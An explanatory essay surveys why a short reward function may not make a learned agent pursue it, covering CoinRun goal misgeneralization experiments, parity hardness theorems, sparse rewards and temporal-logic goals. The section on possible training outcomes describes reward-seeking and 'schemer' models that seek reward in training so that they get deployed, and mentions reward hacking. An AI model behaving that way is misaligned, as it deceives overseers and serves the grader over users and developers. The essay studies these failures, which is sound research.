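# Writing down a simple objective versus getting a learned system to pursue it

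## What it means to write a goal down and to train it in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. A designer writes a rule that awards points, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The rule can be very short. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. Touching the coin earns a fixed number of points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The coin is worth 10 points in the version used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

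A programmer can write that rule in one line, but after training the agent might pursue either coins or something else that appeared with the coin in every level it played. The same uncertainty applies to other goals that are easy to state, such as winning a game of Go or making as many diamonds as possible.

### The parts of the set-up

The *reward function* is the rule that awards the points. It takes a situation, an action and the next situation, and returns a number. The *written goal* is the outcome it rewards, as the designer stated it. In CoinRun, the written goal is to touch the coin.

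The agent acts through a *policy*, the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the screen's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible move. The *learned goal* is the outcome the trained policy steers towards. Nobody writes this goal down, so an observer has to infer it from how the agent behaves in new situations or from the network's internal workings.

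The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets during training and how often each one comes up. CoinRun's situations come from a level generator, which makes each level from one of 2³² numbers called seeds. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained without any limit on levels met about two million different ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on levels they had not met, and some gap remained even at 16,000. But the generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent can train on two million levels and learn a lot about jumping over obstacles without learning what to do when the coin is somewhere else.

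### How the reward reaches the network

The standard way to train a policy on a reward function is a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Write θ for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. One run through a level is an episode, τ, and R(τ) is the total reward it earned. Training tries to raise the average of R(τ), which we can call J. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-gradient chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, derives the direction in which to move the parameters:

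$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

The derivation starts from the probability of a whole episode, which is the chance of the opening situation multiplied, for each step, by the chance that the policy picks the action it picked and the chance that the game moves on as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The reward function does not depend on θ either, so its gradient is zero. Taking the gradient therefore leaves a sum over the agent's actions, multiplied by the total reward as a plain number.

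The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make a given action more likely in the situation where the agent took it. The update makes that change for every action in the episode, scaled by the score. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe this as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". The agent learns to copy its own past behaviour, and it copies high-scoring episodes more strongly. In OpenAI's sample code, the function that computes the update takes observations, actions and a list named `weights`, which contains the episode's score repeated once for each action.

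Suppose an agent plays two levels. In one it reaches the coin after 200 steps and scores 10 points, and in the other it hits an obstacle at step 80 and scores nothing. The update pushes up the probability of all 200 actions from the successful run, including any pointless hops, with a weight of 10 on each. The 80 actions from the failed run have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the update.

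In practice programmers refine the weights with a *value network*, also called a critic, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the update in this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left(G_t - V_w(s_t)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here G_t is the reward that came after step *t*, V_w(s_t) is the value network's prediction, η sets the size of each update, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for slightly less. Ignoring the discount, if the value network predicts 6 points at the start of both levels, the first action of the successful run gets a weight of +4 and the first action of the failed run gets −6. The agent therefore learns from outcomes that are better or worse than predicted. The value network trains alongside the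 policy, by reducing the gap between its predictions and the reward received. It can respond to different features from the policy, as it did in the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues.

Neither formula includes a term for the coin. The network never receives the text of the rule, only numbers attached to its actions. Suppose a second designer replaces the coin rule with one that gives 10 points for reaching the spot at the far right where the coin sits during training. Every training reward stays the same, so every update does too, and if both designers start from the same random seed, they end up with identical networks. Because they wrote different goals, at most one of them can be right about what the agent pursues.

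Language models are a slightly more complicated case because a developer can put the rule into the prompt, and earlier training on human text may have taught the model what graders tend to reward. The update still works by making some actions more likely and others less likely.

### Short to write and easy to learn

Calling a goal simple can mean two things. One is that it has a short *description length*, the length of the shortest statement of the goal in a given language, such as a programming language. By that measure, "10 points if the character touches the coin" is very simple. But the line is short only because the game's source code already tracks the coin's position in a variable. The policy network has no such variable, so it has to learn to detect the coin from coloured pixels and then connect that detection to movement.

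The other meaning is that the goal is easy to express in features a network already has or can readily acquire. "Go right" needs no coin detector, so a network may learn it sooner than "get the coin", even though a programmer could type either rule equally quickly. This depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and its training method, which is their tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Conversely, no programmer can write a short rule for identifying a picture of a face, but networks learn to recognise faces from examples without much trouble.

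Human intuition is a poor guide here because a human brain comes with its own features. *underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels* argues that the difference between worthwhile and worthless happiness feels to a person like a single obvious quantity, like the difference between red and blue. For a learner without human values, the boundary may be far more irregular and take many more examples to learn. *What Values May an AI Learn?* raises a similar worry that the concept of love may come less naturally to AIs than most human concepts do.

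*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* briefly mentions a further complication. Arguments about simplicity are usually about the goal alone, but a trained network also has to hold all the machinery that turns the goal into action. The goal "make paperclips" is short, but a system that pursues it has to work out how to make paperclips in each new situation, while a habit like "run right" produces a move directly.

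### The claim at issue

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi or maximize the number of paperclips, and wrote that such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Others have since used diamonds as the example. The argument is that these goals take much less to specify than human values, so a designer has fewer things to get wrong. One objection is that a goal can be easy to write down and still hard to train in. A short reward function for paperclips affects a network only by weighting the actions it takes in training, and the network may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward. But Bostrom did not assume any particular way of building the AI, and if programmers could write a goal directly into a system's planning code, writing the goal down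 would be much closer to getting the system to pursue it. He added in a footnote that his broader thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, is about what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

### Four things training could produce

An agent trained on the CoinRun rule until it collects the coin almost every time may have learned the written goal. If so, it heads for the coin wherever the coin is.

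The system may instead have learned a *proxy*, a feature or outcome that goes together with the written goal in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. Reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for touching the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal more precisely as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to the written goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the written goal when the proxy relies on features that the network's inductive bias favours, or when it is denser, meaning that it gives the agent feedback more often. They also give two conditions that must hold for this to happen, though neither guarantees it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the reward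 in training and then stop tracking it.

A third possibility is a mixture of motivations that depends on context. The agent might go for the coin when the coin is close and run right otherwise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a mixture a kludge, and gives a reason to doubt that very piecemeal kludges will last. They do badly in each new training environment, so the update there favours a more general motivation that would have scored well. This reasoning is weaker when there are few environments. If developers only use a handful of reward functions, one habit per reward function may be enough for a top score.

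Finally, the agent might pursue the reward itself, and collect coins only because they bring reward. This is *reward-seeking*, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, as opposed to what users or developers want. A small network that plays CoinRun from pixels is unlikely to do this, since it has little opportunity to form beliefs about a grader. A language model is more likely to, although researchers dispute whether trained agents optimize reward. The same essay describes a related type, the schemer, which has some unrelated long-term goal and seeks reward in training so that developers will deploy it.

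*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the written goal. Langosco and colleagues tried to define this exactly by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent is pursuing a goal from a list of candidates, or it is a device running through fixed reactions. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the goal-pursuing explanation fits its path better, on average, than the device explanation. They checked the definition in a small grid world, where they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when it walked efficiently to the goal's former location, and a 0.07 probability when it got stuck. The computation becomes intractable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition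 never specifies what counts as low reward.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent scores badly on a reward function that may have nothing wrong with it, whereas in the more familiar problem, an agent exploits a badly written reward function and scores well while doing something the designer dislikes. The word "proxy" can cause confusion, because writers on reward hacking often use it for the flawed reward function itself rather than for a goal the agent has learned.

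### Telling them apart

In ordinary CoinRun levels, all four agents run right, avoid the obstacles and collect 10 points. Langosco and colleagues borrow the term *experimental unidentifiability* for cases like this, where the observed behaviour is optimal under two or more goals that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A *distinguishing situation*, in which the candidate goals lead to different results, helps identify an agent's goal, while more footage of ordinary levels does not. The table shows the expected behaviour in two distinguishing situations. In the last column, the coin is back at the far right, and the agent knows that a switch near the start gives 20 points and ends the level.

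| Learned goal | Ordinary level | Coin in the middle of the level | Switch that pays 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs right, gets the coin | Turns aside for the coin | Ignores the switch, gets the coin |
| The right-hand end | Runs right, gets the coin | Runs on to the end | Ignores the switch, runs to the end |
| The coin if close, otherwise the end | Runs right, gets the coin | Takes the coin if it passes nearby | Ignores the switch, runs right |
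| The reward | Runs right, gets the coin | Turns aside for the coin | Presses the switch |

Moving the coin distinguishes an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues the right-hand end of the level, but not from one that pursues reward, because reaching the coin still gives reward wherever it is. Each test can distinguish only between goals that lead to different behavior in that test. An agent that runs past a moved coin might be heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and it takes another test to find out which. Mixtures of goals are the most difficult case, since an agent can act like a coin-seeker in every level the researchers try and switch to something else in a level they did not think of.

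A few distinguishing situations in training may not be enough either. Suppose the coin is out of the way in one level in a thousand, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it. The agent loses all 10 points available on that level, which lowers its average score by only 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score could therefore still produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if distinguishing situations are rare enough, approximately maximizing expected reward can still produce policies that pursue the wrong goal.

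The difference matters most after training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that near-identical training behaviour can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", depending on the motivation behind it. For a language model, the equivalent of the switch is a change in what the model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes this change by training a model further on synthetic documents that describe what the grader rewards. In these documents, the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. The researchers then measure how often the model does what each side prefers.

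## Short rules and rewards that gradient descent fails to learn

A rule can be very short and still defeat gradient descent, and the standard example is parity. Take a string of bits and choose some of the positions. The parity rule asks whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. If `x` holds the bits and `S` holds the chosen positions, one line of Python computes it:

`sum(x[i] for i in S) % 2`

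Suppose there are three bits and the chosen positions are the first and the third. The string 101 has two 1s in those positions, so the answer is 0, for even. The string 110 has one, so the answer is 1, for odd. The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to work out which positions were chosen.

The trouble is that a nearly correct guess looks no better than a bad one. Here is the target next to a guess that has one position right and one wrong:

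| String | Target: bits 1 and 3 | Guess: bits 1 and 2 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half the strings of a given length. With 30 bits, a guess that is wrong about only one position therefore scores 50%, the same as a coin flip, so a learner that improves by small steps has no gradient to follow.

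### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound. Write p_w(x) for the output of a network with weights *w*, and h(x) for the target rule, which now returns +1 or −1. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight. If training minimizes half the squared error, the gradient of the average error is

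$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_w(x)\,g(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(x)\,g(x)\right]$$

The first term does not depend on the target, so any information in the gradient about the target must come from the second term, which measures how strongly the target correlates with each entry of g.

Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so mathematically they behave like perpendicular directions. No fixed function can point strongly in a huge number of perpendicular directions at once: its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own average square. Adding this up over all the weights gives a total of at most G(w)², where G(w)² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g. If there are |H| candidate targets, the average candidate gets at most 1/|H| of that total:

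$$\mathrm{Var}(H, F, w) \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}$$

The left-hand side is the average squared amount by which the gradient changes when one candidate replaces another as the target.

With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible choices of positions, or about a billion candidate rules. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is then typically no bigger than G/32,768 (the square root of the bound). Programmers usually estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, with a sampling error of roughly G divided by the square root of the batch size. A batch would therefore need about a billion examples, roughly the number of 30-bit strings, for the signal to match the noise. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it.

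Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew a random parity for each input length *d* and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* units, which is enough to represent every parity on *d* bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of updates fell as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers on a fixed set of pictures. Each picture was a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and its label was whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned to label the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

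Averaging gradients and taking small steps fails here even though the examples contain plenty of information. Each labelled string gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions count. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, recovers the full set of positions from slightly more examples than there are bits in a string.

Parities over a few bits are also much easier to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proofs that gradient methods learn a parity of *k* bits out of *d* from roughly d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 3 bits out of 30, that is about 900 examples.

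### One fixed parity, and the effect of the starting weights

The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues averages over all candidate targets. A designer has one particular rule in mind, which might be easy to learn even if the average rule is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that, for one common kind of network, any fixed parity over enough bits is hard to learn, including the full parity, which counts every bit.

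The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The networks are trained by *perturbed gradient descent*, which adds a little random noise to each step of gradient descent. The theorem assumes that all input strings are equally likely, that the starting weights and the noise follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and that training minimizes the negative of the average product of output and target. This loss is −1 if the network computes the parity and 0 if its output is unrelated to it. With high probability, the loss stays within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, where |S| is the number of positions that count toward the parity, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|.

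With the constant of 18, the bound for 30 bits is e^(−30/18), or about 0.19, so the guarantee becomes vacuous after a handful of steps. The theorem is informative only for parities over hundreds of bits or more, so it can't by itself explain the failures researchers see at 30. It also doesn't cover squared error for whole networks, or ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, and list identifying that class as an open problem.

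The proof depends on the initial weights of a single hidden unit. If they are random Gaussian, the unit's correlation with the parity is exponentially small, so the gradient is too weak relative to the noise and the weights drift randomly. The correlation is far larger if the unit weights all the relevant bits equally. Abbe and colleagues found that this difference can determine whether the network learns at all. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 by coin flip. With Gaussian starting weights and everything else unchanged, it needs exponentially many steps.

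If the bits are also written as +1 and −1, a hidden unit with ±1 weights adds up *d* terms that are each +1 or −1. The total determines how many terms are −1, and that count determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that depends only on the unit's weights. So every hidden unit already contains enough information to determine the parity, and the output layer only has to extract it. The result still holds if the weights are disturbed by up to about 1/*d*, but not if the disturbances are large.

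Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They construct a network and starting weights, without knowing the target, so that training makes the network carry out another learning algorithm, such as one that solves the parity equations. This construction fails with full gradients and a tiny amount of noise, because averaging over many examples blurs the details of each one.

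So the claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities is false unless it restricts the starting weights. But the construction doesn't help someone train an ordinary network, because the designer has in effect written a better learning algorithm into the weights. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use the construction instead of the algorithm it imitates.

### A reward that the agent never reaches

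A reinforcement learning agent may get no feedback, whereas the learner in the parity problem gets an answer for every example. Suppose an agent chooses among 4 actions at each step and earns 1 point only if it performs one particular sequence of 20 actions. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 4²⁰, or 1.1 trillion, tries. At a thousand tries per second, the first success would take about 35 years on average.

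Until the agent first earns a reward, every episode scores zero, so the policy gradient doesn't change the policy. A value network doesn't help, because it learns to predict zero, which matches the rewards the agent receives. Learning fails even though the reward function is extremely short and contains no mistake.

One remedy is to reward progress. If the agent also earns a point after every fifth correct action, it faces four searches of 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities each, or around 4,000 tries in total, assuming it reliably repeats what it has already learned. But the designer now has to know the intermediate steps, and the reward function rewards them as well as the final goal.

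Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a task with no agent. Each example was a set of small images of sloping lines, and the label was whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. Networks that also received the direction of each line learned well within 2,500 updates. Networks trained only on the final answer learned much more slowly, even with 20,000 updates, and made no progress when each example had enough images.

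Collecting diamonds, a recurring example of a simple goal in this subject, has been tested in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, build a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer that learned to collect diamonds without any human demonstrations. Dreamer learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from Dreamer's actions, and practises inside those predictions. It found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. The other algorithms tested got as far as the iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine a diamond, but never found a diamond.

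The agent earned +1 for each of 12 milestones up to and including obtaining a diamond, according to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. Earlier milestones included making planks, building a furnace, mining iron and forging an iron pickaxe. Twelve rewards are still sparse in an episode of up to 36,000 time steps, which is why the result impressed researchers. But an agent that always reached the first eleven milestones and never obtained a diamond would earn eleven twelfths of the maximum reward.

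The researchers also made the search easier by reducing crafting to a single abstract action and making blocks break faster. In the normal game, breaking a block can require holding down a button for hundreds of consecutive steps. Hafner and colleagues note that a policy that picks its actions partly at random could not feasibly learn to do this, which is a smaller version of the 20-action problem.

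A later version, Dreamer 4, had different help. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They marked 20 tasks in the recordings and attached a reward to each. At test time, a fixed series of prompts specified which task the agent should do next, so part of the plan for reaching a diamond was outside the network. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and got a diamond in 0.7% of them.

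Both agents show that reinforcement learning can produce diamond-collecting behaviour when someone supplies the milestones. Their results are weak evidence that a one-line diamond reward would be enough, and do not show what the agents were pursuing. An agent that pursues each of the twelve items for its own sake would earn the same points as one that pursues the others only as a means to the diamond.

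### Goals in temporal logic

Some researchers write goals as logical formulas because rewards are awkward to design. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. Its formulas can be very short. "Eventually reach the goal" is `F goal`, and "the pole always stays up" is `G up`.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can learn such goals with the usual kind of guarantee. Under that guarantee, a user chooses a margin of error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy within ε of the best possible one. The number of steps it needs may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of situations and actions. A temporal-logic goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed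 number of steps is always enough to settle whether the agent has met it.

One example uses two worlds that look the same at the start. The agent is in a waiting state and has two actions. In world A, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability *p*, and action 2 leads with the same probability to a trap the agent cannot leave. Otherwise nothing happens. In world B the actions are swapped. An agent that always picks the correct action is certain to reach the goal eventually, but it has to find out which world it is in. The chance of seeing any movement in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If *p* is one in a million and the agent gets 10,000 tries, that is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases it has learned nothing and has to guess. For any number of tries, there is a *p* small enough to make the chance of learning anything this low.

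Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed to succeed reliably rose steeply as *p* fell.

Unlike the parity obstacle, this one applies to every learning algorithm, whether or not it uses gradients, and comes from ignorance about the environment. Certain kinds of extra knowledge remove it. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm with a full guarantee if the user can supply a bound on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives one that needs no such bound for goals of the form "eventually reach". It guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and tightens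 its error margins at each stage. With probability one, it produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards, but that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the user can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

A deadline also removes the problem. If the goal is "reach the coin within 1,000 steps", we can tell after 1,000 steps whether the agent met it, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Many training tasks have such time limits.

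Discounting later reward also makes learning tractable, but it changes the goal. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a risky route that reaches the goal in 10 steps 90% of the time is worth about 0.81, and a safe route that always reaches it in 100 steps is worth about 0.37. The discounted reward therefore favours the risky route, even though the safe route is more likely to satisfy `F goal` ("eventually reach the goal"). Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no translation of `F goal` into discounted reward avoids this kind of mismatch.

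### Which kind of simplicity networks favour

There is good evidence, however, that neural networks favour simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly gave random weights to a small network with seven input bits and recorded which function it computed. A small number of simple functions turned up again and again. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven bits, so practically none would have turned up twice if all were equally likely.

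The bias found in random weights seems to survive training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often trained networks arrive at each function with how often random weights that fit the training data would give it. The frequencies matched closely. Mingard and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, that starting weights which weaken the bias also make networks generalize worse on simple targets.

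In the seven-bit experiment, the researchers measured a function's simplicity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. By that measure the full parity is simple, because a few instructions generate its list for any number of bits. Its outputs for three bits, in counting order, are 01101001, and each further bit extends the list with a copy of itself in which the 0s and 1s are swapped.

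These findings are consistent with the parity theorems, because the relationship that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found is only an upper limit on how common a function can be. A function with a complicated output list must be rare, but one with a simple list may be common or rare. So the bias is a reason to expect a network to learn something simple in this sense, but a much weaker reason to expect it to learn the particular simple function a designer has in mind.

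Description length also depends on the language. For two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the shortest descriptions of any object *x* satisfy

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c_{AB}$$

where c_AB is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. The constant is the same for every object, so for very long descriptions it hardly matters. But goals like "make diamonds" are short, and an interpreter may be thousands of lines long. Changing the language can easily reverse which of two short goals is shorter.

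For more limited languages the gap can be exponential. Compare parity over all of 30 bits with a majority vote over the same bits:

| | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `sum(x) > 15` | `sum(x) % 2` |
| Terms needed in a plain OR of ANDs | 145,422,675 | 536,870,912 |
| ReLU units enough to compute it | 2 | 31 |
| Gradient descent from ordinary random weights | Learns it easily | Makes little or no progress |

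The two Python lines are almost identical, and both formulas in the second row are very long. Describing the rules as neural networks doesn't explain the failure either, because parity is short in that form too. Shoshani and Shamir show that a network with one more unit than there are relevant bits is enough, with weights of moderate size, but gradient descent still doesn't find a good solution.

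*Sensitivity*, or how often changing a single bit changes the answer, separates the two rules better than length does. Changing one bit always changes a parity over all the bits, but it changes a majority vote only when the vote is close. Each bit on its own also gives some information about the majority but none about the parity. Length is misleading in temporal logic too. The formula for "*a* holds for 100 steps" has 100 terms and is learnable with guarantees, while the much shorter `F goal` is not.

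### Ordinary goals and parities

The parity theorems show that an objective can fit in one line of code and still be hard to train in. They give much less reason to think that coins, wins or diamonds are hard to learn, because most goals that people care about come with clues that gradient descent can build on. Abbe and Sandon make this argument about images in their 2018 paper. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already correlates slightly with the colour of that pixel, so gradient descent can strengthen that correlation and build from there. Parities over many bits have no such intermediate steps.

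Most of the goals in this subject are more like the picture than the parity, because they come with partial clues. In CoinRun, an agent that moves right a little more often reaches the coin a little more often. In Go, having more stones or territory is correlated with winning. Training relies on such clues, but a network can also learn to pursue a clue as a proxy instead of the goal. Parity is unusual in having no partial clues, so a network that fails to learn it usually ends up guessing rather than competently pursuing something else.

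The negative results also assume that the network's initial weights are unrelated to the target. A language model that has already trained on a large amount of human text may well have internal features for diamonds, for winning and for whether a number is odd or even before a developer begins to reward it. If it can run code, it can solve the 30-bit problem immediately with the one-line program for parity. For such a model, acquiring the concept may be the easy part. Reward still has to connect the model's choices to that concept rather than to one of the many others that would have earned the same score, and theorems about parities don't establish how often that happens.

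## Experiments in which small agents learned a proxy for their reward

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on four simple games, each with a short, correct reward function, then changed one thing about the levels and watched what the agents did. The agents were neural networks that started from random weights and saw only the game's pixels. They usually trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps and did not see the changed levels until the test.

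| Game | Reward for | Training levels | Changed levels | Behaviour in the changed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Runs to the far right and generally ignores the coin |
| Corner maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Yellow-line maze | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem, no yellow line | Goes to the gem 89% of the time |
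| Keys and chests | Opening a chest | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects every key before opening the last chest |

The agents mostly kept their skill at getting around. Each result also held up when the researchers retrained with different random seeds.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In every CoinRun training level, the coin was at the far right. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, so this one case is enough to show that a correct one-line reward is not sufficient to make a network pursue the written goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often the problem occurs, because the coin's position never varied in training.

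An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the number of coins collected overstates how much the agent seeks them. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so it may have had some influence on where they went.

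Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the coin had practically no influence on their agent, which earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. They used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as in the original experiment. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one algorithm, and training on more levels of the same kind doesn't fix it.

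In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) trained their own CoinRun agents and found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If that is right, saying that the agent prefers the wall to the coin is a little misleading. The network started with no concept of a coin, and it could collect every coin in training by running right, so training did little to make it learn one. A network that could already recognise coins might learn something different from the same levels.

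This also affects how to classify the failure. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally define as being able to learn the task quickly with a little extra tuning. They include CoinRun among their examples, but an agent that must first learn to see coins is a less clear example than one that sees the coin and runs past it.

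When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for moved coins much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. At 2%, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average, so a small loss was enough for the policy gradient to change the agents' behavior. In the replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a different training objective for cases where levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy are much rarer than 2%.

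### The policy and the value network learned different proxies

To test what the value network of their CoinRun agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues also gave it 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

To find out whether the policy was heading right or heading for the end wall, the researchers changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The value network's prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had been pursuing what the value network rated highly, the agent would have stopped there or turned back.

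So the policy had learned to move in one direction, even though the value network had learned to assign high value to a particular place. They could differ because the agent doesn't use the value network to choose its moves. That network is used only in training, where there was nothing beyond the wall.

The result makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its value network. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the value network had learned the true value of every situation. "The agent's learned goal" can also be ambiguous within a single trained system, since the policy and value network here share most of their layers and still disagree.

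### Corners, lines and keys

The corner maze resembles CoinRun, but its proxy was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the top right corner in which the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted reward. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents needed only a modest spread of coin positions near the end of the level, so the variety needed to remove the proxy differs from game to game.

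The yellow-line maze is a different kind of test because the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so position gave no clue. In the changed levels, it had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the original line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

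Whether this choice was a mistake is debatable. The reward function rewarded a yellow line, and the changed levels did not contain one. The agent misgeneralized if the designer wanted lines but did the right thing if the designer wanted yellow things, and training gave it no way to tell which the designer wanted. In this case the experiment reveals the network's inductive bias more than any departure from the written goal.

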